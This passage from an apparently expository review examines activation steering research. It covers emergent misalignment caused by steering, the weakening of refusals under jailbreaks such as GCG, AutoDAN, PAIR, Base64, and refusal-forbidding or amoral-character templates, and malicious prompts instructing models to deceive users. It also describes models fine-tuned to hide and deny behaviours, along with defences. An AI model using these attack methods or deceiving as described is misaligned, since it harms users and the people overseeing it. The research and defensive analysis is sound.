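Better support comes from an experiment with a different purpose. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered models while the models read the request and wrote the first three tokens of the answer, then switched the controller off. The models still wrote long harmful answers, so steering the later tokens is evidently unnecessary. But the experiment can't separate the effect of steering the opening from that of steering the request, because later tokens can still attend to the request's steered activations. Steering each without the other would separate the two effects.

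### From one narrow task to many kinds of harm

Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Cao and colleagues tested whether steering can reproduce this effect, called emergent misalignment. They derived a steering vector from a model trained on insecure code, added it to the original model, and sent the steered model harmful requests of 16 kinds, from disinformation to financial crime. They counted an answer only if a judge found it both harmful and coherent.

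For Qwen3.5 27B, the share of such answers rose from 0 to 23.3 per cent on one set of requests and from 0 to 35.3 per cent on another, with increases in all 16 categories. Five other models showed the same tendency. The table gives the results on the first set, in per cent.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
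| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

Steering did more harm than fine-tuning in every row. The steered models also gave more usable answers, because the fine-tuned models often inserted irrelevant code and the steered ones did so less often. But Cao and colleagues multiplied the steering vector by three, so the results compare amplified steering with ordinary fine-tuning and do not show that steering is inherently more harmful.

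Vectors derived from models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips also led to harmful answers. With a vector from a model trained on secure code, the steered model gave no harmful answers on either set, and nearly all of its answers were coherent. This control shows that not every vector of this type breaks Qwen3.5's refusals at this strength. It also seems to conflict with the random-vector results, though Cao and colleagues used other models and may have steered them less strongly relative to the activations.

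The term "emergent misalignment" may be too strong here. Researchers who study it in fine-tuned models distinguish it from a loss of refusals. A model that is misaligned in this sense can volunteer hostile or reckless views in answer to open questions and still refuse a direct request for something dangerous. Cao and colleagues tested only direct requests. They showed that a vector from one narrow task weakens refusals across many subjects, which is serious, but they did not show that the steered model acquires bad aims.

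Their tests at different strengths also show that a low share of harmful answers does not always mean the model is safe. With one set of layers in Qwen3.5 27B, the share of coherent harmful answers rose from 0.3 per cent at strength 1 to 37.4 per cent at 2.5, then fell to 12.8 per cent at 3 and 0 at 5. At strength 5, only 4 of the model's 313 answers were coherent, so an evaluation that reported only the harmful share would have made the most damaged model look as safe as the original.

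### Side effects beyond refusal

Besides training models to refuse harmful requests, developers train them to avoid stereotypes, invented facts and flattery, and a controller could disturb any of these. Siu and colleagues measured such effects across nine aspects of safety: refusal, explicit and implicit bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviour towards users, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with five methods, including CAA, to reduce bias, hallucination and, as a test of robustness, refusal.

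They summarise the side effects in one number, which they call entanglement. If $y_d$ is the unsteered score on test $d$ and $y_d'$ the steered one, then over the $n$ tests outside the target

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\left(y_d' - y_d\right)^2}$$

Squaring the changes gives large ones more weight and prevents gains from cancelling losses. $E$ therefore measures how much the scores change, not whether they get worse. A controller that moves only one of four tests by 30 points has an $E$ of 15, and so does one that moves all four by 15, whether the scores go up or down.

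All five methods had substantial side effects. Social behaviour, which includes sycophancy and attempts to prolong a conversation, was the most fragile, with losses of up to 76 per cent. Removing refusals often damaged answers to simple moral questions too, by up to 26 per cent. Both figures are the worst among dozens of combinations of model, method and target, so a typical controller would do less damage. But the standard procedure discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a small amount, so most of the side effects come from controllers that look mild in everyday use.

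Steering against hallucination also shifted the models' political views, by as much as 25 per cent to the right in one case and 28 per cent to the left in another. Siu and colleagues do not claim to know why. The direction of the shift varied from model to model, so a developer who has checked a controller on one model would have to check it again on the next.

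## What happens on inputs unlike those the controller was built from?

Inputs may differ from those used to build the controller in topic, wording, system prompt or language. Some users will phrase harmful requests to get round the model's refusals, and some conversations will run for many turns. Any of these distribution shifts could weaken the controller's intended effect or worsen its side effects. The side effects are the greater safety concern, because a developer will probably notice if the controller stops working on unfamiliar prompts, but may not notice if it works as intended and also weakens refusals.

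In Raj's sycophancy experiments, the median vector kept less than half of its effect when the subject changed. Most other tests change the text around the question rather than its subject.

### Changed wording and instructions

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of how CAA vectors generalise, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built vectors for 40 sets of questions, mostly about personality and opinions, in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they took the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted the logit of the opposite answer. They did this at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the differences, and called its slope the steerability. If the line rises from −1 at a multiplier of −1 to 2 at a multiplier of +1, the steerability is 1.5.

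Steering was uneven even on questions like those used to build the vector. For several behaviours, it moved the model in the wrong direction on nearly half of the questions. An average can easily hide this. If 60 per cent of questions have a steerability of 2 and the rest have −1, the mean is 0.8, which looks like a modest success. Part of the variation came from the format. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was labelled "A" and others when it was labelled "B", although Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels. There is no reason to expect a vector that has partly captured a quirk of two-option questions to work as well on other text.

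They then added instructions that told the model to show more or less of the behaviour, either in the system prompt or before the user's question. To measure how well a vector $v_A$ built under prompt $A$ transfers to prompt $B$, they compared it with a vector built under $B$ itself:

$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, B)}{s(v_B, B)}$$

If the transferred vector has a steerability of 0.9 under the new prompt and a purpose-built one has 1.5, the ratio is 0.6.

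Vectors that worked well under the original prompt usually worked well under the changed one. The rank correlation between steerability under the two prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But a rank correlation would be perfect even if every vector lost half its effect, and average steerability did fall, particularly in Qwen. Transfer also tended to be worse when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts, though this relationship was weak (−0.26 and −0.46). Tan and colleagues point out that this is a concern because people often use steering to get behaviour that a model does not normally show.

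Braun looked for the source of the unevenness in 36 similar sets of questions. Steering was more reliable when the contrast pairs' activation differences pointed in similar directions. In the toy model from earlier, the two differences have a cosine of 0.82, so they agree closely. Braun also built vectors from seven styles of prompt. They pointed in distinct directions but performed about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Rewording the contrast pairs is therefore unlikely to help when a behaviour steers badly. Braun's explanation is that a single direction approximates some behaviours poorly.

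### One setting for every condition

A developer who deploys a controller will rarely retune it for each new kind of prompt. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore used separate calibration questions to choose one steering strength for each method, then kept it fixed for three tests, which they call gates. The first checks whether steering works on ordinary questions, the second whether scores on capability benchmarks hold up, and the third whether steering still works when the prompt is changed. The changes included adding a role or preamble, rewording the template, and using Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols.

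The table gives the average probability of the target answer under CAA.

| Target and model | Not steered | Steered | Steered, added role | Steered, new template | Steered, Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination: Llama 2 7B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Hallucination: Llama 2 13B | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Hallucination: Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
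| Hallucination: Gemma 7B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Refusal: Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Refusal: Llama 2 13B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Refusal: Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Refusal: Gemma 7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Some roles and templates raised the score, and others lowered it. Ding and colleagues conclude that steering interacts with the surrounding prompt in ways that depend on the model. However, their main comparison doesn't include an unsteered model given the same altered prompts. The added role alone could have caused the rise from 0.75 to 0.86 and some of the falls.

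The Base64 results are probably less bad than they look. All 16 scores for CAA and a second method, inference-time intervention (ITI), lie between 0.46 and 0.51, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing between two options. The simplest explanation is that these models could not read the encoded questions, in which case no controller could have steered the answers sensibly.

This also affects the verdicts. The third gate uses the worst ratio of the altered score to the original one, and Base64 produced the worst ratio in all eight combinations of model and method tested on refusal. Only CAA on Gemma 7B passed this gate, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.48/0.58). It had the lowest original steered score of the eight, so its score had the least room to fall. The failures at the first gate are more informative. All eight combinations failed it on ordinary questions, because it requires a high score,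 a clear improvement and consistency across questions together.

Ding and colleagues also report that translating the questions, or giving the model fewer worked examples, can weaken steering and make it less consistent. They measured capability only on unaltered prompts, so their results do not show whether side effects grow under any of these shifts.

### Ordinary and adversarial requests

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested side effects under shift directly. They call a controller specific if it changes only its target, and they distinguish three kinds of specificity:

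- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities survive.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour survives. A controller that reduces false refusals, for example, should leave refusals of harmful requests alone.
- Robust specificity means that the related behaviour also survives a shift in the inputs, such as an adversarial prompt.

The study tested five steering methods on four instruction-tuned models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The first used the difference between average activations, much as CAA does, and the second used the weights of a classifier trained to tell good examples from bad. The third trained the vector directly to make good answers more likely, and the fourth combined that with the classifier. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, took a direction for false refusals, reduced its overlap with the direction for justified ones, and removed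 the resulting direction from the activations.

Steering in the first use case was meant to reduce false refusals. To protect justified refusals, Goyal and Daumé included refusals of harmful requests among the examples to imitate. They also chose a steering strength that widened the gap between compliance with harmless and harmful requests. For the adversarial test, they put each of 25 known jailbreak prompts in front of each of 100 harmful requests, for 2,500 combinations. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, scored the answers. The table gives safety scores out of 100, and the scores after steering are averages over the five methods.

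| Model | Ordinary harmful requests: before | After | Adversarial requests: before | After | Fall across methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | 93 | 55 | 30 | 19 to 30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88 | 88 | 60 | 47 | 5 to 18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95 | 90 | 92 | 82 | 8 to 15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92 | 96 | 60 | 46 | 10 to 16 |

Goyal and Daumé conclude that steering largely preserves safety on ordinary harmful requests but consistently damages it on adversarial ones. They report that Llama 3.1 8B's score on adversarial requests fell by 35 to 55 per cent, or 19 to 30 points from a starting score of 55.

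The contrast depends partly on where the scores start. If refusal works like the threshold in the earlier example, few requests are close enough to the threshold for steering to tip them over when the score is 97, and many more are when it is 55. Log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, allow for this by stretching the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. The difference-in-means vector took Llama 3.1 8B from 97 to 93 on ordinary requests and from 55 to 27 on adversarial ones. If we treat the scores as shares of safe answers, the falls in log-odds are 0.89 and 1.20, which are much closer than 4 points and 28. With the classifier's vector, the ordinary score fell by more in log-odds than the adversarial score, 1.57 against 1.30. For this model, steering may have weakened refusals about equally on both kinds of request.

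The comparison is fairer for Llama 3.2 3B because its two scores start only 3 points apart. The average loss was 5 points on ordinary requests and 10 on adversarial ones, and the classifier's vector lowered both scores by 8 points. Three of the five methods caused statistically significant losses on ordinary requests, so testing on those requests was enough to reveal a problem.

The other two models give better evidence of a contrast between ordinary and adversarial requests. In Gemma, every method raised the safety score on ordinary requests by 4 points but lowered it on adversarial ones by at least 10. A uniform weakening of refusal could not explain both changes. The rise may be noise, since the ordinary requests come from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful ones. But even if safety on ordinary requests stayed the same, something about the adversarial prompts made steering more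 damaging.

Goyal and Daumé suggest that a jailbreak prompt makes the activations for a harmful request resemble those for a harmless one. A vector built to make the model comply with harmless requests would then also push it toward complying with the disguised request. They support this with a two-dimensional plot of activations from one layer, where jailbroken requests lie close to harmless ones. The explanation is consistent with their data, but a two-dimensional plot cannot show how later layers use the remaining dimensions.

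Including harmful requests in the training examples did not help much. With or without them, the difference-in-means vector lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on adversarial requests by 28 points. The intended effect carried over well to a second, harder set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Four of the five methods raised Qwen's compliance on this set from 52 per cent to between 86 and 90 per cent, so a developer who looked only at this result would have considered the controller a success.

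General abilities mostly stayed intact, though the test was not very sensitive. The one clear failure was the directly trained vector in Qwen, which lowered the MMLU score by 29 points and the GSM8K score by 17. Two methods lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by 7 or 8 points. Goyal and Daumé do not count these drops as significant, but they would exceed all of Raj's loss budgets.

### When the context is misleading

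In the second use case, Goyal and Daumé steered the same models to follow a supplied passage even when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. Without steering, a model may answer from memory instead, which is a problem for any product that feeds documents to a model. The related behaviour to preserve was answering correctly from memory when there was no passage. For the shifted test, they wrote passages that were on the right topic but did not answer the question. For example, they paired a question about who won a basketball championship in 1994 with a passage that gave the winner for 1996.

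The table gives the percentage of questions for which the model gave the desired answer before and after steering, again averaged over the five methods. The desired answer is the passage's answer in the condition with the contradicting passage and the original answer in the other two conditions.

| Model | Contradicting passage | No passage | Misleading passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 → 55 | 49 → 47 | 46 → 22 |
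| Qwen2.5 7B | 55 → 80 | 42 → 44 | 25 → 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52 → 63 | 32 → 28 | 22 → 7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55 → 66 | 18 → 17 | 14 → 3 |

This is stronger evidence for the central contrast than the refusal experiment. Before steering, Llama 3.1 8B scored 49 per cent with no passage and 46 per cent with a misleading one. Steering lowered those scores by 2 and 24 points respectively, a difference that the starting points can't explain. The steered models could still recall the answers when nothing distracted them, but they lost the ability to tell when a passage was worth following.

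The controller's training examples covered useful passages and missing ones but no irrelevant ones, so nothing in them distinguished following a relevant passage from following any passage. The controller arguably did what it was trained to do, but the failure still matters because a search tool will often return irrelevant documents.

### Honesty in unfamiliar settings

The most encouraging evidence on transfer comes from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026). They steered Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B towards honesty or compassion while a malicious system prompt instructed the models to do the opposite. In a typical honesty test, the model has supposedly made a mistake, such as missing a security hole in someone's code. The system prompt instructs it to deflect, and the affected user asks what happened.

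For each trait, they used 50 training scenarios in which the model had answered under both a good and a malicious system prompt. They trained a classifier to separate the two sets of activations, which gave them a direction and also a boundary $m$ between good and bad. Let $\rho$ be a token's coordinate along the direction. Herbster and colleagues compared three ways of changing it:

- Fixed addition adds the same amount to every token, as in CAA.
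- Target projection moves every token below the boundary to a chosen value $s$ and leaves the others alone.
- Mirror projection also acts only below the boundary, but in proportion to the distance: $\rho' = \rho + 2\alpha(m - \rho)$.

With the boundary at 0, a fixed addition of 4, a target of 10 and a mirror strength of 4, three tokens would change as follows:

| Original coordinate | Fixed addition | Target projection | Mirror projection |
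|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| −0.1 | 3.9 | 10 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The two projection methods differ most for the middle token, which is barely below the boundary. Target projection moves it a long way, while mirror projection hardly moves it.

Herbster and colleagues chose the layer and strength that gave the highest trait score while keeping coherence at or above 90 per cent of its normal level. These are the results for honesty steering in Llama. The MASK benchmark measures how often a model's statements match its beliefs when a prompt pressures it to lie.

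| Method | Honesty score under the malicious prompt | MASK honesty (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not steered | 24 | 53.6 | 82.2 |
| Fixed addition | 75 | 77.1 | about 69 |
| Target projection | 77 | 81.2 | 65.8 |
| Mirror projection | 62 | 75.5 | 78.9 |

With an honest system prompt and no steering, the honesty score was 93, so steering recovered much but not all of the loss. Steering raised compassion scores from 25 to between 71 and 78, close to the 81 that a compassionate system prompt produced. The steered scores come from steering every token, including the system prompt. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the answer, honesty reached 38 to 42. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from weakening the malicious instruction before the model starts to answer.

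All three methods transferred well to MASK, including in Qwen, where they raised honesty from 63.2 per cent to between 76.0 and 78.8. The side effects varied much more. Target projection lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points, more than fixed addition did, although it was designed to avoid steering on text that needed no correction. Herbster and colleagues explain that neutral text, such as exam questions, often fell below Llama's honesty boundary. The classifier was trained only on honest and dishonest answers about mistakes, so its training did not determine where an exam question should fall.

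The chosen strength made this worse by putting the target 36 standard deviations above the average honest answer (measured over whole-answer averages, which vary less than single tokens). Target projection would have moved neutral tokens just below the boundary all the way to that target. Mirror projection, which pushes such tokens only slightly, lost about 3 points. In Qwen, target projection under honesty steering lost only about 0.6 points, which is consistent with the problem being the position of Llama's boundary rather than the method itself.

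Mirror projection also produced the smallest gain in honesty, so some of its advantage may come from steering less. A toxicity experiment suggests that this is not the only reason. Fixed addition raised Llama's non-toxicity score from 19.6 to 85.0, but at that strength, on ordinary requests, a judge preferred the steered model's answers only 6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no loss. Mirror projection raised the score to 79.0, and the judge preferred its answers to ordinary requests between 49 and 53 per cent of the time at every strength tested.

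Herbster and colleagues then used the same honesty direction in three settings far from the original scenarios. One was a text version of the game Among Us, in which two "impostors" have to deceive the other players. Steering only the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49 per cent to 95 per cent with target projection and to 80 per cent with mirror projection. They attribute this to honesty because, they say, neither method measurably reduces capability. But their own MMLU result for target projection in this model conflicts with that claim, and impostors that had become worse at reasoning would also lose more often. The rise to 80 per cent with mirror projection is better evidence that honesty carried over.

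The second setting was AuditBench, a collection of models fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator tries to identify the behaviour. It succeeded 42 to 44 per cent of the time without steering, and 83 to 91 per cent of the time when it could steer the suspect model with either projection method. The benchmark's original honesty vector had achieved 35 to 39 per cent. Herbster and colleagues credit both their training data and their steering methods for the improvement, but don't separate their effects.

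For the third setting, they fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, after which 40.7 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A vector from the original model raised the fine-tuned model's MASK honesty from 46.2 per cent to 79.4 with target projection and 74.6 with mirror projection, above the original model's 56.3, so the honesty direction evidently still worked after the weights changed. But about half of the misalignment remained, with 24.2 per cent of answers still misaligned under target projection and 20.8 per cent under mirror projection.

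These results show that a steering vector can capture more than the format of its training examples. Herbster and colleagues did not test harmful requests, so the results don't show whether honesty steering affects the model's refusals. They list refusal as future work. Because the vector transfers so widely, any unmeasured side effect could also appear across a wide range of inputs.

### Long conversations and agents

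Herbster and colleagues also tested whether steering keeps working over a conversation. One copy of the model played the steered assistant and another played the user, for five turns in 20 honesty scenarios and for ten turns in 40 compassion scenarios. All three methods kept the intended trait at a high level throughout.

The side effects of fixed addition grew during the conversations. In Llama's compassion conversations, coherence declined over the ten turns, and the share of repeated four-word sequences within a single answer rose from about 4 to 18 per cent. Mirror projection stayed stable, and target projection was in between. One plausible cause is that each new prompt includes the model's earlier answers, along with any repetition in them. A controller that passes every single-turn test could still fail this way after a dozen exchanges. The experiment tracked honesty, compassion and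 text quality, but not whether knowledge or refusals declined over the conversation.

Few other tests of this kind exist. Herbster and colleagues observe that nearly all evaluations of steering use single-turn prompts. Their Among Us experiment comes closest to testing an agent, since the steered models play a long game against other models. It does not involve browsing the web, running code or operating other software. An agent that does these things reads a lot of text that neither its developer nor its user wrote, including irrelevant search results and, sometimes, instructions planted by an attacker. These conditions resemble those in which Goyal and Daumé found the largest losses.

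## Can a controller be built that leaves capability and safety alone?

Most of the vectors in these experiments were built with only the target behaviour in mind, so some of their side effects may be avoidable. A developer could remove the part of a finished vector that weakens refusals, make the controller act only on certain inputs, or limit the side effects while choosing the intervention. Each method learns from examples, so a good result on similar examples would show little. Tests on attacks and abilities that were not used to build the controller are more informative.

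### Deleting a direction from the vector

The simplest repair is to remove the part of a steering vector that lies along the refusal direction. In the audit of six chat models, this undid only a small part of the damage. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, therefore search for a better direction to delete. They take a finished CAA vector $v$ and a direction $r$ of length 1, which is random at first, and compute

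$$v' = v - (r\cdot v)\,r \qquad\text{and}\qquad v^* = \frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert v'\rVert}\,v'$$

The first step removes everything in $v$ that lies along $r$. The second restores the vector's original length, so that the correction does not simply weaken the steering. They then adjust $r$ step by step to make the steered model as likely as possible to refuse harmful requests, subject to two constraints:

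- On prompts about the target behaviour, the corrected vector has to give nearly the same next-token probabilities as the original vector.
- On harmless prompts, the steered model must not become more likely to refuse than the unsteered one.

The measure of refusal is the probability of words such as "sorry" and "cannot" in the first four tokens of the answer. A constraint gains weight in the calculation when the current $r$ violates it and loses weight when $r$ satisfies it. Correcting one vector for a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters took about 90 minutes on a single graphics processor.

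Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness in three models. They sent each steered model the harmful requests from JailbreakBench, both plain and with six kinds of attack, and a separate automatic judge scored the answers. The table gives the average attack success rate, in per cent, at a steering strength of 1.

| Model | Not steered | Steered | Refusal direction removed | Corrected vector |
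|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

Removing the refusal direction recovered at most 8 points. The learned correction brought the average attack success rate to within a point of the unsteered level in Llama and below that level in both Qwen models. It also prevented most of the worst failures. In Llama, the most damaging combination of behaviour and attack succeeded 51.2 per cent of the time with the original vector and 8.3 per cent of the time with the corrected one.

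Three of the attacks were templates that Li and Kasneci had also used to build the correction. One requires the model to open with an agreeable phrase, another forbids typical refusal phrases, and the third assigns the model a character without morals. The other three attacks were not used to build the correction, and they search for a prompt that works. GCG adds strings of tokens to the request, AutoDAN evolves a prompt with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR repeatedly rewrites the request. The next table gives the change in attack success from the unsteered level, in percentage points, for the original vector and then the corrected one.

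| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +5.6 → −10.5 | +16.2 → −19.2 | +5.5 → +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +16.9 → +0.7 | +36.7 → +2.5 | +8.0 → +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +12.4 → +1.9 | +14.3 → +0.1 | +8.2 → +1.5 |

This is good evidence that the correction is not just fitted to three templates. It also worked at strengths up to 1.5, although the search had used only 0.5 or 0.25. Li and Kasneci report that attack success stayed within 5 points of the unsteered level throughout, but this holds only for averages over the three behaviours. With the corrected corrigibility vector at strength 1.5, attack success in Llama was still 12.5 points above the unsteered level under one template and 10.8 under another. The original vector had raised it by about 47 points in both cases.

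The corrected vectors mostly kept their intended effect. GPT-4o scored open-ended answers for the target behaviour from 0 to 10, and the corrected vector's effect averaged 104.9 per cent of the original's in Qwen2.5 7B, 87.6 per cent in Qwen2.5 14B and 112.6 per cent in Llama. It was weakest in Qwen2.5 14B under positive steering, at about 75 per cent of the original. The rate of false refusals hardly changed on ordinary instructions, and on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, it was never more than 3.2 points above the unsteered rate.

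The search did not include general capability, and the correction did not restore it. Llama scored 81.9 per cent on GSM8K without steering. At strength 1, the original vectors lowered that score by 5.6 to 6.8 points and the corrected ones by 6.2 to 7.2. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering away from self-awareness lowered the TriviaQA score by 9.5 points before the correction and 7.9 after it. A corrected vector can therefore restore almost all of the lost safety and still exceed a 3-point limit on capability loss like Raj's. Some scores barely changed, such as Qwen2.5 14B's GSM8K score under positive steering.

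Each vector seems to need its own correction. The directions learned for the three behaviours overlapped only partly, with cosines of 0.24 to 0.84 between them. When Li and Kasneci removed the average of the three directions from a sycophancy vector in Qwen2.5 7B, the rise in attack success shrank from 10.6 to 4.7 points. A correction learned specifically for the sycophancy vector lowered attack success to 5.5 points below the unsteered level. They also corrected a vector that shortens answers, which has no obvious link to safety but had raised average attack success by 8 points. The correction lowered the average to 12.3 points below the unsteered level and kept the answers just as short.

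### Is the harm a separate part of the vector?

Li and Kasneci conclude that the part of the vector that damages safety is "separable" from the part that changes behaviour, but elsewhere they call it "tightly entangled" with the steering effect and with appropriate refusals. Their evidence for entanglement comes from Llama's corrigibility vector, for which they dropped the constraints one at a time. The table gives changes from the unsteered model, with attack success and false refusals in percentage points.

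| Version | Attack success | Behaviour score | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +18.4 | +1.68 | −1.8 |
| Corrected, both constraints | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
| No limit on false refusals | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
| No need to keep the effect | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Neither constraint | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Removing both constraints lowered attack success by only 2.3 points more than the full method did, but it made the model refuse about half of the harmless prompts and reversed the effect on corrigibility. The reversal is partly due to the refusals, since a model that refuses to answer cannot display the behaviour.

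Some of this damage comes from how the search measures safety. The measure keeps improving as refusal words become more probable, even after the model has returned to its original level of refusal, so an unconstrained search keeps pushing the model towards refusing everything. The constraints might have mattered less if the search had stopped at the original level, which makes the ablation weaker evidence of entanglement than it seems.

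The claim of separability also needs qualifying, because deleting a direction is less innocent than it sounds. Suppose that the first entry of a two-entry vector tracks the target behaviour and the second tracks refusal. The vector $v = (5, 0)$ strengthens the behaviour and leaves refusal alone, so it contains nothing harmful to remove. Now delete the direction $r = (0.6, -0.8)$. The dot product $r \cdot v$ is 3, so

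$$v' = (5, 0) - 3\,(0.6, -0.8) = (3.2, 2.4)$$

This vector has length 4, and rescaling it to the original length of 5 gives $v^* = (4, 3)$. The "deletion" has kept 80 per cent of the behavioural effect and added a push towards refusal that the original vector did not have. In general, the procedure can turn $v$ into any vector of the same length that is less than 90 degrees away from it. This would explain how corrected vectors could make the Qwen models safer than they were without steering, which removing a harmful part could not do on its own.

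The two descriptions are compatible if "separable" has a modest meaning. The experiments show that a vector fairly close to the original has much the same effect on behaviour and does much less harm to safety, but not that the original can be split into a useful part and a harmful part. That distinction may not matter to a developer, who may need only the better vector. It matters more for the theory, because finding a different vector reveals little about how the model organises behaviour and refusal.

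The same geometry applies when Li and Kasneci delete two, four or eight directions instead of one. Deleting one direction from the power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5 7B preserved the vector's effect best, and they take this as a sign that one direction is enough. But deleting one freely chosen direction can already produce every vector within 90 degrees of the original, so deleting more cannot produce any new ones. The differences between these versions must come from where the search happened to end.

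In Qwen2.5 7B, adding the corrected vectors at strength 1 reduced the success of AutoDAN by 19.2 points on average, and subtracting them reduced it by 31.8 points. This also does not fit a single refusal coordinate, because adding and subtracting the same vector would move that coordinate in opposite directions. The result would make more sense if the model had several refusal directions and a strong enough signal along any one of them led to a refusal.

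### Steering only some inputs

A controller that leaves harmless prompts alone cannot damage the model's performance on them. Sheng, Shen and colleagues apply this idea to a controller that makes models refuse more attacks. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed steering vector with one that depends on the activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,M P h$$

The matrix $P$ removes everything in $h$ that resembles a harmless prompt, and the matrix $M$ turns what remains into a push towards refusal. They build the two matrices as follows:

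1. Record the activations at the last token of about 14,000 harmless prompts, most of them general instructions.
2. Find the directions in which these activations have little or no component, known as their null space. $P$ keeps only the part of an activation that lies in these directions.
3. Record the activations for 2,000 harmful prompts and fit $M$ by linear regression, so that $MPh$ comes as close as possible to the refusal vector for each of them.

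Suppose activations have only two entries. Harmless prompts give activations such as (5, 0) and (8, 0), which vary only in the first entry, and a harmful prompt gives (5, 4). $P$ sets the first entry to zero, and $M$ turns the resulting (0, 4) into the refusal vector, say (4, 2). The harmless prompts get no steering at any strength, because $P$ reduces their activations to (0, 0). A new prompt with the activation (6, 1) would get a quarter of the refusal vector, (1, 0.5), whether it was an unusual harmless question or a well-disguised attack.

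The protection is less exact in a real model. With 14,000 activations in a space of about 4,000 dimensions, there is generally no direction in which all are zero. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the 60 per cent of directions with the smallest components as if they were zero, so harmless prompts still get a small push.

They compared this controller with one that adds the refusal vector to every prompt. Their seven attacks included GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. The table gives the average attack success rate, the share of XSTest's harmless questions that the model answered, and GSM8K accuracy, all as percentages.

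| Model | Measure | Not steered | Refusal vector on every prompt | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success | 52 | 0 | 8 |
| | Harmless questions answered | 92 | 4 | 91 |
| | GSM8K | 81 | 65 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Attack success | 79 | 0 | 3 |
| | Harmless questions answered | 97 | 72 | 96 |
| | GSM8K | 96 | 1 | 95 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Attack success | 75 | 1 | 2 |
| | Harmless questions answered | 82 | 6 | 79 |
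| | GSM8K | 79 | 0 | 79 |

Adding the refusal vector everywhere stops the attacks but ruins the models. AlphaSteer stops nearly as many attacks with little measured harm to the models. The main exception was an attack that hides the request in a cipher, which still succeeded on Llama 37 per cent of the time.

Sheng and colleagues trained the controller without any of the seven attack types or harmful questions used in the test, so the safety results come from unfamiliar attacks. The capability results are less independent of the training data, because its harmless prompts included 900 maths problems. When they rebuilt the controller without any maths, the GSM8K score was unchanged in Llama and one point lower in Gemma. In Qwen it fell from 95 to 91, five points below the score without steering. The test had only 100 problems, so that five-point gap could easily be noise, but it could also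 be real.

The protection carried over because maths problems produce activations much like those for other harmless prompts. The directions that $P$ removes covered 92 per cent of the maths activations when the training data contained no maths, and 97 per cent when it did. Text in an unusual format or a rare language might resemble the training prompts less and so get less protection. Sheng and colleagues tested instruction-following, borderline questions and maths, but not factual knowledge, and they list larger models and reasoning models as untested.

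The steering strength also needs careful tuning. Against one version of FlipAttack, which scrambles the order of a request's characters or words, the steered model blocked no attacks at strength 0.4, 18 per cent at 0.45 and 84 per cent at the default of 0.5. A developer who reduced the strength slightly as a precaution could lose almost all protection against this attack.

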